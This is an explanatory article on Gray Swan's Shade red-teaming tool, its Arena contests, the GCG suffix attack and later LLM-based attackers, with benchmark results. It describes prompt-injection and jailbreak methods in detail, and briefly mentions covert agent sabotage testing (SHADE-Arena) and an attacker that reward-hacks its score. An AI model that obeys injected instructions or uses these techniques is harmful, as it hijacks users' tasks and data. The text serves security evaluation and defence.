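# Gray Swan's Shade: automated red teaming of language models and agents

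## What Shade is, who makes it and who uses it

Shade is commercial software that automatically attacks language models, and the systems built on them, to find weaknesses before hostile outsiders do. Gray Swan AI, a security company in Pittsburgh, makes Shade and sells it to businesses that use AI and companies that develop AI models. Its best-documented user is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and publishes results from Shade alongside new releases. Much of the product is closed, and most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from Gray Swan's own sales pages and documentation.

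Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. With early chatbots, people mostly typed in provocative requests to see how the model would answer. Many targets are now agents, language models that use tools to run code, browse the web or send email, for example. When an agent fails, it can take harmful actions as well as produce harmful text.

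An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that an AI agent reads during a task, meant to take over the agent's actions. Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise an email from a caterer. Below the menu, in white text on a white background, the sender has written that any AI reading the message should end its summary with a rhyme about penguins. A robust assistant summarises only the menu. A weak one also adds the rhyme, because the worker's request and the caterer's email both reach the model as text, and the model has no sure way to tell which instructions it should follow. The rhyme is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to tell the assistant to forward the worker's last fifty messages to a stranger.

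A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to break its own rules, such as a request for a poison recipe presented as a scene in a novel. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in the email example the user is the victim and the attacker never speaks to the assistant. In the Fortune article *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) described indirect prompt injection as a major security concern now that companies let agents browse the web and act on users' behalf.

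### The company

Gray Swan grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, also in Pittsburgh. Its co-founders include Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, Zico Kolter, the chief scientist, and Andy Zou. When the company began operating publicly in 2024, Kolter was a professor of computer science and head of the university's machine learning department, Fredrikson was an associate professor, and Zou was their doctoral student. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* includes Fredrikson and Kolter, but not Zou, in its list of the company's leadership. The three were already known for GCG, a 2023 algorithm that searches for text that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One of the company's first releases, in July 2024, was a compact open-source version called nanoGCG, according to the timeline in Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

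Two years later, Gray Swan raised money to expand. In the company's announcement of May 28, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) reported a $40 million Series A, the stage at which venture capital firms usually make their first large investment. Wing Venture Capital and Madrona led the round. Obvious Ventures, Snowflake Ventures, Samsung Next, Hudson River Trading and an earlier backer, Magarac Venture Partners, also took part. None of the investors named in the announcement is a leading AI developer, which matters for the conflicts of interest discussed below.

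Link divided the company's platform into three parts: Shade, which attacks; Cygnal, which blocks attacks on systems in use; and the Arena, an online platform where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* advertises another Gray Swan service, private engagements with human experts hand-picked from Arena competitors. The severity ratings and executive summaries advertised there are part of that service, not Shade, though the company sells the two side by side.

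### What a customer connects and what comes back

Shade attacks the customer's own deployment. In *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*, Gray Swan promises to test the exact configuration of model, prompts, tools and data. The prompts include the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user arrives. Testing the whole configuration makes sense because the same model can be safe in one setting and exposed in another. The hidden line in the caterer's email can do little harm if the assistant only reads mail, but much more if it can also send it.

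Shade attacks this target with what Gray Swan's *Your AI Systems Will Misbehave* calls "LLM-based adversarial agents", which are language models that try to make another language model fail. Gray Swan contrasts them with fixed lists of known attacks. Its *Close the AI Attack Surface* describes an attacker that adapts, escalates and chains techniques together. Researchers call this an adaptive attacker, meaning one that changes its next attempt based on how the target responded. If the assistant ignores white lettering, an adaptive attacker might next try a line that looks like a note from the company's own IT department.

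The documentation, Gray Swan's *AI Vulnerability Assessment*, sorts the weaknesses that Shade looks for into five categories.

| Category | What Shade tries to bring about | Damage the company warns of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak attacks | The model drops its safety controls or content rules | Harmful output, harm to the brand |
| Prompt injection | The system follows malicious instructions hidden in an input | Unauthorised actions, exposed data |
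| Data leakage | The system gives up training data or sensitive information | Privacy breaches, stolen intellectual property |
| Behavioural manipulation | The system acts outside its intended limits | Disrupted service, wrong answers |
| Policy violations | The system produces content that breaks an organisation's or a regulator's rules | Legal liability |

The categories overlap, since an assistant that recites the penguin rhyme has both followed a prompt injection and acted outside its limits. The definitions are also loose. The documentation places prompt injections in "user inputs", which, read strictly, would exclude the caterer's email. Elsewhere Gray Swan extends the term to instructions in external data, which is the sense that matters for agents.

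After a run, the customer receives a report. According to Gray Swan, every finding comes with an analysis, a reproducible test case and advice on fixing the problem. The test case is probably the most useful part, because an engineer can replay the attack to confirm that it works, then replay it after making a change.

Gray Swan wants customers to run Shade continually. Software teams commonly use an automated pipeline that builds and tests a program each time someone changes it, and Shade can run alongside the other tests there. In *Find AI Failures Before They Find You*, Gray Swan proposes running the same adversarial scenarios after every model update, prompt change or policy revision, to make sure that fixing one weakness doesn't create another. Each scenario is a test case consisting of a task, an environment and a harmful outcome that the attacker tries to bring about.

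That proposal is in some tension with Gray Swan's promise, in *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, that every scan includes the latest attacks from the Arena. A fixed set of attacks lets a team compare this month's system with last month's. Newer attacks give a more realistic picture of the current danger, but if more of them succeed, either the system has got weaker or the attacker has got stronger. A customer would want to see separate results for old and new attacks, and Gray Swan does not explain in its descriptions of these runs whether Shade provides them.

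Companies buy Shade through Gray Swan's sales team, which tailors the installation to each organisation. There is no public price. The analyst firm Verdantix says Shade is intended for security teams and the engineers who build or deploy models, to use when testing a system before it goes live.

The lack of error rates is more serious than the missing price. Neither the product page nor the documentation gives figures for how often Shade misses a weakness that a skilled human would find, or reports a success that a human would not count as one. Customers can check for false alarms because the reported cases are reproducible, but this doesn't help them find misses. Without a miss rate, they cannot tell whether a clean report means that the system is strong or that Shade's attacks are weak.

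Gray Swan also discloses little about the attacker itself. It says that the attacker uses language models. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers AI developers a "custom LLM attacker" trained on strategies from the Arena, which fits the description of Shade, although Gray Swan does not use that name for the offer. Gray Swan does not state in its sales material which model does the attacking, how many attempts it makes before stopping or what decides whether an attempt has succeeded. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full description of a good attacker would help criminals build one.

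### Cygnal, the companion product

Shade finds vulnerabilities before a system is released. Cygnal is a safeguard, meaning a protection added around a model, that runs after release while people are using the system. Customers often install it in a gateway, the software that relays a company's requests to language models.

*Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, documentation from Gray Swan's partner LiteLLM, gives the clearest account of how Cygnal works. Cygnal examines a conversation and returns a violation score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning a policy breach is more likely. It also lists the numbers of the rules the conversation seems to break and flags suspected indirect prompt injection. The gateway can then block the request or let it through and continue monitoring. In the caterer example, Cygnal would ideally flag the white lettering before the assistant acted on it.

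Screening adds a delay, which Gray Swan (2026) put at roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds when it announced an integration with TrueFoundry, another gateway maker. Gray Swan said the gateway runs the check and the call to the model at the same time, so users should not notice the delay. Accuracy is the harder trade-off. A customer who blocks at a low score stops more attacks but also more innocent requests, so a block rate means little without the false positive rate that goes with it. Gray Swan claims the best block rate, false positive rate and speed on the market, but does not give the figures alongside the claim.

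The company presents the two products as a loop in which Cygnal guards against whatever Shade finds. Link stated that attack records from the Arena are used to train the models behind both products. If both were trained on the same examples, Cygnal may do well in Shade's tests partly because it was trained on similar attacks, and an outsider using different methods could have more success against it. Gray Swan has not published a test showing how large this effect is. A buyer could limit it by having someone else attack the protected system as well.

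### Who uses Shade

The strongest evidence that Shade is in use comes from Anthropic, because a customer's own technical documents are better evidence than a vendor's website. Anthropic names Shade in several of its system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model, and gives numerical results for attacks on Claude agents.

A search for "Shade" in those system cards will also turn up SHADE-Arena, which is unrelated to Gray Swan or its Arena. SHADE-Arena (Subtle Harmful Agent Detection and Evaluation), published in 2025, is a test suite for sabotage by AI models. It gives an agent an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and measures whether the agent can complete both without a second model noticing. SHADE-Arena therefore tests for covert harm by the agent itself, while Shade simulates an outsider who tries to mislead or hijack the agent.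 The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic has reported results from both.

For other developers, the evidence is mostly about Gray Swan rather than Shade itself. Kahn named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies whose models Gray Swan helps test before release. That help could involve Shade, but it could equally be a public contest, a benchmark or one of the private arenas with vetted participants that Gray Swan runs for AI developers. Link described Gray Swan's platform as "used by Anthropic, OpenAI, and Meta" but did not say which of its three parts each company used.

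Gray Swan's count of system cards has the same limitation. In May 2026 Link gave the number as 11. A longer list in Gray Swan's *AI Agents That Do What They’re Told* has 19 entries: 14 for Claude models, three for Google's Gemini, one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The company claims that its research "directly informed" the safety evaluations of these models, which is a broader claim than saying Shade was used in them. The list does show that most of the documented work is for one developer, Anthropic. An earlier version, on Gray Swan's page on emerging threats, had nine entries, all for Claude models.

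The logos on Gray Swan's home page are even weaker evidence, because the company doesn't connect any of them to a particular product. It displays the logos of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, under the words "trusted by".

The least evidence is available on whether ordinary businesses use Shade. Link reported more than 20 customers across AI developers and large enterprises but did not break the number down or name an enterprise that runs Shade. The data company Snowflake is both an investor and a partner, but that doesn't show it uses Shade, because the partnership concerns run-time protection, as do the integrations with LiteLLM and TrueFoundry. Companies rarely advertise which security tools they use, so Shade may well have corporate users that nobody has named.

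### Commercial ties and the company's reply

Gray Swan has a stake in its test results for three reasons. It sells a remedy for the weaknesses it finds, it takes money from developers whose models it assesses, and its chief scientist has held a senior post at one of those developers.

Gray Swan sells both the test and the remedy, which gives it a reason to find problems. This arrangement is common in computer security, and a decent argument for it is that people who know how attacks work are well placed to stop them. The reproducible test cases also limit the incentive, because a customer who doubts a finding can replay it before buying anything.

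With AI developers, Gray Swan has an incentive to be lenient. It offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" and comparisons against rival models, and it also sells a form of safety training to makers of open models. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for the Arena contest that Kahn reported in October 2026. Gray Swan may hesitate to embarrass such clients. But its value to any one developer depends on its reputation for breaking models that others cannot break, and a soft test would be of little use to engineers who want to know what real attackers will find.

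OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024. The following month he became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release on safety grounds, and he kept that role when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. He has therefore helped oversee safety at OpenAI while serving as chief scientist of Gray Swan, which tests models from OpenAI and its competitors. None of this shows that he has influenced a result, but it gives readers a reason to want Gray Swan to publish its methods when it ranks OpenAI against other developers.

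The company now publishes such comparisons on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This is a sound precaution, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Gray Swan has also tested a model labelled with its own name, "Gray Swan Cygnet", and includes the results in the tracker.

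Similar questions arose early in Gray Swan's history. In July 2024 the company issued a statement because one of its advisers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, was associated with SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models (Gray Swan, 2024). The company said it had no position on the bill and would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing provisions.

Expectations of outside evaluators have since become stricter. More than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter which asks that organisations working inside AI companies to assess their risks have no other significant commercial business with those companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set a similar condition, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and presented METR, a nonprofit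 that tests advanced models, as one organisation in that role. Gray Swan sells a testing tool, and a supplier need not meet the standard for an auditor. But by that standard, a Shade result should not count as an independent audit merely because an outside company made the tool.

Gray Swan's reply is an independence policy, published with the methodology of the Frontier Hazard Tracker. There the company describes its work as independent safety evaluation, promises to publish every result, keeps a log of changes and invites readers to report errors. Publishing every result stops a tester from dropping those a client dislikes, but the promise applies to the tracker's benchmarks. A private Shade run ends in a report to the customer, and the product documentation does not require either the customer or Gray Swan to publish it.

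## How automated attacks are generated, from GCG to trained attackers

Gray Swan has not published Shade's code or explained how it trains the attacker, but researchers elsewhere have described comparable systems in detail. Gray Swan's founders helped write one of the early papers in the field, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presented Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

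GCG showed that a program could find jailbreaks, which people had mostly had to write by hand. The models it broke are long out of date. Newer attackers work differently, but they keep its basic idea of trying a change, measuring whether it helped and building on whatever worked.

### How GCG searches

GCG adds a string of text, called a suffix, to the end of the user's request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues targeted the opening because a full answer could take many forms, and a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to answer the request. The restatement is needed because a suffix that only had to produce the word "Sure" could succeed by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

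A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated from the text before it. GCG tries to minimise the negative logarithm of that product:

loss = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely, and it would reach zero if the model were certain to begin that way.

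Testing every possible token in every position would take far too long, so GCG uses gradients to choose which swaps to test. In each round, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens to estimate roughly how much each swap would lower the loss. It shortlists promising swaps for each position and draws a random batch of candidates from the shortlists. It then runs the model on each candidate to get the exact loss, and keeps the candidate with the lowest.

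Suppose a model is instructed never to recite rhymes about penguins, and the suffix starts as three filler words, "lamp river seven". With that suffix, the model gives the opening "Sure, here is a rhyme about penguins" a probability of 1% (a loss of 4.6, using natural logarithms). GCG uses the gradient to choose two possible replacements for each word, then draws three of the six to test. Replacing "lamp" lowers the probability to 0.5% (a loss of 5.3), replacing "river" raises it to 2% (3.9), and replacing "seven" raises it to 4% (3.2). GCG keeps the replacement for "seven" and starts the next round from the new suffix. The gradient wrongly predicted that replacing "lamp" would help, because it estimates the effect of a tiny change and a new word is a large one, so GCG computes the exact loss for each candidate it tests.

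In the real experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and each position had a shortlist of 256 replacement tokens, giving 5,120 possible swaps. GCG tested 512 of them per round for 500 rounds, or about 256,000 trials for one suffix.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses across requests, adding a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They trained one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of them against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models. AutoPrompt, an older method that picks a single position to change in advance each round, did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2.

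### Transfer to closed models

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their models' weights private, so Zou and colleagues could not run GCG on them. Instead, they developed suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested whether the suffixes transferred to the closed models, using 388 harmful requests.

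| Closed model | Request alone | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several suffixes works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column uses the most lenient measure of success, since an attacker with several suffixes gets several chances. Google's PaLM 2 also had a harder test than the other models, because the researchers sampled eight answers each time and counted a success if any of them complied. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher figures for the two OpenAI models, 87.9% and 53.6%.

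Zou and colleagues suspected that text tuned on one model works on another because the models are similar. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and the attack transferred best to GPT-3.5. By the same reasoning, the low success rate against Claude 2 may be partly due to its being less similar to Vicuna, as well as to better defences. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model. The researchers suggested training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether attacks on those copies would transfer better.

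More optimisation did not always help. Over the 500 rounds, success against closed models rose and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models flattened out. The later suffixes were apparently overfitted to quirks of the open models that the closed ones did not share.

Transfer is still relevant to Shade. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that the Shade attacker in its coding tests first improves against an earlier set of models, then attacks the newest ones in the same scenarios. A low success rate on a new model could therefore mean that the model is robust, or that the attacker learned tricks that only worked on the earlier models. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, where an agent operates a screen, the attacker optimises directly against the test cases.

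### The limits of GCG

GCG needs the model's weights, so it can't be used directly against most commercial systems. Its suffixes also look like gibberish. A few contain readable fragments that roughly ask for an answer starting with "Sure", but a person or a filter could easily spot them as suspicious. In a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, this only matters if there is a filter. Nonsense in the caterer's email would be more likely to reveal the attack.

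GCG also seems to work less well on larger models. Tan's *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* tested it on three open models with roughly 0.5 billion, 1 billion and 20 billion parameters, and found that success fell as size increased. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the three models came from different developers and differed in more than size.

Gray Swan nevertheless made GCG faster and easier to use with *nanoGCG* (2024). It lets users run GCG with a few lines of Python on models in Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library for open models. The company offered it as a strong baseline for people testing their own systems. The tool still needs a model whose weights the user can load.

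### Language models as attackers

Anthropic says Shade's agents "combine search, reinforcement learning, and human-in-the-loop insights" to get better at exploiting a model's weaknesses. No public document explains how Gray Swan implements any of the three, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) uses all of them and gives the details. The paper attacks 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

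Nasr and Carlini had both worked on GCG, but by this time they and their colleagues considered gradient attacks unreliable. They recommended having a language model write the attacks instead. A language model writes in ordinary sentences and needs to see only the target's replies, so it can attack closed models.

"The Attacker Moves Second" describes every adaptive attack as a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, selects the promising ones and updates whatever produces the next batch. GCG fits this description because it uses the gradient to propose token swaps and the loss to score them. The paper's search and reinforcement learning attacks differ mainly in the update step, which changes the collection of attempts that the attacker draws on in search and the attacker itself in reinforcement learning.

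**Search.** The attacking model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a goal, a selection of earlier attempts and a record of how the target responded to each, then wrote eight new versions. A separate model scored every attempt from 1 to 10 and commented on it in writing. Scores are more useful than a plain yes or no early on, when every attempt fails, because they show which came closest. The program kept the best attempts in a grid sorted by length and diversity, so the grid didn't fill up with near copies of one idea.

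The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting, a defence that marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it. The fixed attacks in a standard test suite succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the same defence. The search attack also succeeded more than 95% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. One successful injection against Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task.

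**Reinforcement learning.** The attacker had five tries in each session and saw the target's response and a score after each one. Its best score counted. It ran 32 sessions for each test item, and the training algorithm then adjusted its weights to make high-scoring approaches more likely. The researchers also gave the attacker the methods section of the paper describing each defence, which is more help than most real attackers would have.

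Against one defence, the attacker made almost no progress at first, then found a few partial successes by chance and quickly refined them into a working attack. It also reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a training method whose inventors included Gray Swan's founders, Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson.

A trained attacker learns to do whatever raises its score, which isn't always what its makers wanted. In a test of StruQ, another defence, the goal was to make the model output a particular phrase. The attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to continue a repetition. This revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their reported successes by hand. Shade must also have some way of deciding when an attack has worked, and its results depend on how accurate those decisions are.

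Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and people beat every challenge. On a subset that allowed a direct comparison, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. This suggests that people still found attacks that the search missed, but it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search, because the 100% combines the results of many people.

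The GCG experiments had already suggested that combining automated attacks with human insight could help. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. Anthropic's phrase about human insight could refer to this kind of editing, to researchers steering a run, or to training on attacks that people wrote in the Arena.

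### A smaller attacker trained for agents

Large attacking models are slow and expensive to run thousands of times. In *SIRAJ*, a Microsoft paper, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same results from a much smaller model. Their system targets agents and needs no access to the agent's inner workings.

SIRAJ starts from a list of the agent's tools. A language model works out specific harms that those tools could cause, such as leaking a password by email, and writes test cases for each one. Some cases involve a malicious user, and others involve a malicious instruction in the agent's environment. If the agent refuses, the attacking model reads a log of what the agent did, chooses from a library of persuasion strategies such as urgency or false authority, and rewrites the case. The attacking model gets three attempts.

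To train the small attacker, the researchers first had DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, attack agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They collected 1,950 examples from its successful attempts and trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to imitate them. They then trained Qwen3-8B further using reinforcement learning, with a reward that had several parts. After weighting, a successful attack earned 1 point, keeping the original harm and task intact earned up to 0.4, and following the required format earned up to 0.75.

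The 0.4 discourages the attacker from cheating by turning a dangerous request into a harmless one, which the agent would carry out. A well-formatted, faithful attack that failed could still earn 1.15 of the possible 2.15 points. But the training algorithm compares attempts with one another, so once they all follow the format, success accounts for most of the difference in their scores.

Training raised the small model's success rate from 25.5% to 54.3% on cases that a GPT-5 agent had at first refused. DeepSeek-R1 reached 52.2% with ordinary prompting and 54.3% when told to organise its reasoning in the same way as the small model. The small model had trained only against GPT-5-mini, so its success against GPT-5 was another case of transfer. When all of an agent's tools were new to the small model, it did worse than DeepSeek-R1. The agents ran at their lowest reasoning setting, in simulations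 much simpler than a real company's files and websites.

*AgenticRed* (2026) automates the design of the attacker itself. It generates whole red-teaming systems, tests them against a target model and keeps the best in each generation, much as Nasr and colleagues' search attack does with individual prompts.

### The difference from a fixed scanner

Many security tools replay prewritten attacks. A well-known example for language models is garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA. Its probes mostly send a model prepared prompts, and its detectors check the replies. A few probes generate new attacks as they run, so the difference from Shade is partly one of emphasis. Gray Swan describes a sharper difference, saying that Shade "doesn't run a checklist" and generates novel inputs.

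Nasr and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on fixed attacks. They tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. A set of fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while their search succeeded 96% of the time. Training a model on known attacks, or on similar ones, may not make it resist new ones.

Part of that gap comes from the search having many more tries, not from adaptation. SIRAJ offers a fairer comparison because it gave DeepSeek-R1 three attempts under each condition. When the model wrote each attack independently, it succeeded in 34.2% of the cases that a GPT-5-mini agent had first refused. Seeing its own failed attacks raised this to 37.8%, and seeing what the agent had done in response raised it to 45.6%. Feedback helped, but independent attacks alone reached three-quarters of the highest success rate.

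Fixed probes are still worth running because they take few resources and give the same test every time. A model that fails a well-known attack has a problem whatever else it can withstand. Passing is weaker evidence, because an attacker can try something that isn't on the list. Adaptive tools can miss things too. Nasr and colleagues caution that their own automated attacks can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is sound.

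### What connects GCG to Shade

The clearest connection between Gray Swan and GCG is the people. The company also calls GCG "our work" on its page about the paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and describes the algorithm and its improved versions as still among the best fully automated attacks. Gray Swan seems to have written that within about a year of the paper, well before Nasr and colleagues reported their results.

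Fredrikson has since discussed both kinds of attack in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview released on September 24, 2026. According to the programme's summary, he explained how jailbreaks found on small open models had transferred directly to leading ones, and how to train AI attackers with reinforcement learning. The summary doesn't name GCG or Shade, but the first topic closely matches the story of GCG and the second matches Anthropic's description of Shade.

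None of this shows that Shade runs GCG. The "search" in Anthropic's description could mean a gradient search, an evolving collection of prompts or something else. Shade could not use GCG directly on Claude without the model's weights, and neither company has said that Gray Swan has access to them. Shade could run GCG on an open model and try the resulting text on Claude, as the founders did in 2023, but there is no public evidence that it does.

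## How the public Arena and Shade feed each other

Gray Swan also collects attacks from people through the competitions in its Arena. The company builds benchmarks from the attacks that work and says it uses those attacks in Shade too. There is much less evidence that anything passes from Shade back to the Arena.

### How a competition works

Gray Swan starts by writing scenarios. Each one gives an agent a job, tools and rules, and gives the contestant a harmful outcome to aim for. In one 2025 scenario, a shopping assistant's instructions state that its user is 14, and the contestant has to get the assistant to buy a gun.

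Contestants pick a model to attack without knowing which one it is. In the competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each contestant saw a different set of false names, which made it hard to favour or avoid a particular developer. Contestants write an attack, see how the agent responds and try again. Once an attack seems to have worked, they submit it for judging.

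Software first checks whether an attack succeeded. In a 2025 contest, experts from the British and American governments' AI institutes ruled on appeals. The contest awarded prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model.

### From chatbots to agents

The Arena opened in September 2024, after Gray Swan invited people to register for a jailbreaking championship with $40,000 in bounties. Most targets were chatbots, and they were easy to break. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, told Kahn that open models from Chinese developers often fell within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. In 2025 Gray Swan added contests on agents, on image inputs and on models' internal reasoning.

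On October 20, 2026, the company relaunched the platform with its largest contest yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which offered $300,000 in prizes and added new scenarios each week until November 2. The rules require a person to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. A smaller contest with 24 models followed from November 16 to 27. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

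These were all public contests, in which people attack models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes with the safeguards removed. Participants there are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements, so outsiders rarely learn what they found.

In early December 2026, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker listed 19 challenges, 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. Gray Swan gives the size of its community as 15,000 or 23,000 people, depending on the product page. Far fewer take part in any one contest. The tracker also lists 4,508 red teamers, 1,179 of whom achieved a break, but it is unclear which contests those figures cover.

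### Two competitions in detail

Gray Swan has published papers on two of the contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from the company and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the first, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Dziemian and colleagues described the second, which lasted three weeks.

| | Agent challenge | Indirect prompt injection contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
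| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Contestants in the agent challenge could attack by typing to the agent directly or by using indirect prompt injection, for example through a log file. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Contestants broke every model on every type of harmful behaviour in the contest.

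Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions overall, but in only about 3.4% of attempts (62,000 of 1.8 million). The rates probably differ because one session can contain many attempts. Comparing Arena figures therefore requires checking whether each percentage is of sessions or of attempts.

The second contest used only hidden instructions and also required that the victim not notice the attack. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of its summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

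Most scenarios used two automatic checks. A program looked for the harmful action in the record of what the agent did, and a language model scored the final reply on whether it hid the attack. Dziemian and colleagues chose the passing score based on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using ordinary tools were the easiest targets, at 4.8%, followed by agents operating a screen at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

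These rates are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a criminal would usually have to guess. But they had only one message to trigger it. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the breaks, so a different group might have got different results.

### From a winning attack to a benchmark

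After a contest, Gray Swan can replay the successful attacks against models that were not in it. The first collection of these attacks was the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, made from the 2025 challenge. The researchers filtered the winning attacks with a stricter automatic judge, kept up to five for each pair of model and scenario (4,700 in all), and ran them on 19 models. A single attack per scenario broke the models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks brought most models close to 100%. Most of the 19 had been in the contest, so some of the attacks had been written for them. But the attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

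Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates before choosing attacks from the second contest. Their method catches only exact copies, so when contestants reuse a successful attack with one word changed, it counts as new. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers kept up to nine attacks per pair of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679.

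They replayed these attacks against the original 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% against Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba. The rates are higher than in the contest because every attack in the collection had already worked at least once.

Attacks also transferred much better in one direction than the other. The 44 attacks in the collection that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those developed against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The American standards agency NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped analyse the contest, noted the same pattern. Because of this pattern, a benchmark builder who picks attacks that transfer widely will tend to pick the stronger ones.

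Anthropic used ART in its system cards until 2026, when it retired the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, leaving little room to measure improvement. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan built it with government institutes and several developers, who removed duplicates and selected attacks that transferred well. The IPI benchmark is separate from the collection of 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed.

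In July 2026 Anthropic published these results with Claude Opus 5. They give the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Developer | Broken within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
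| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
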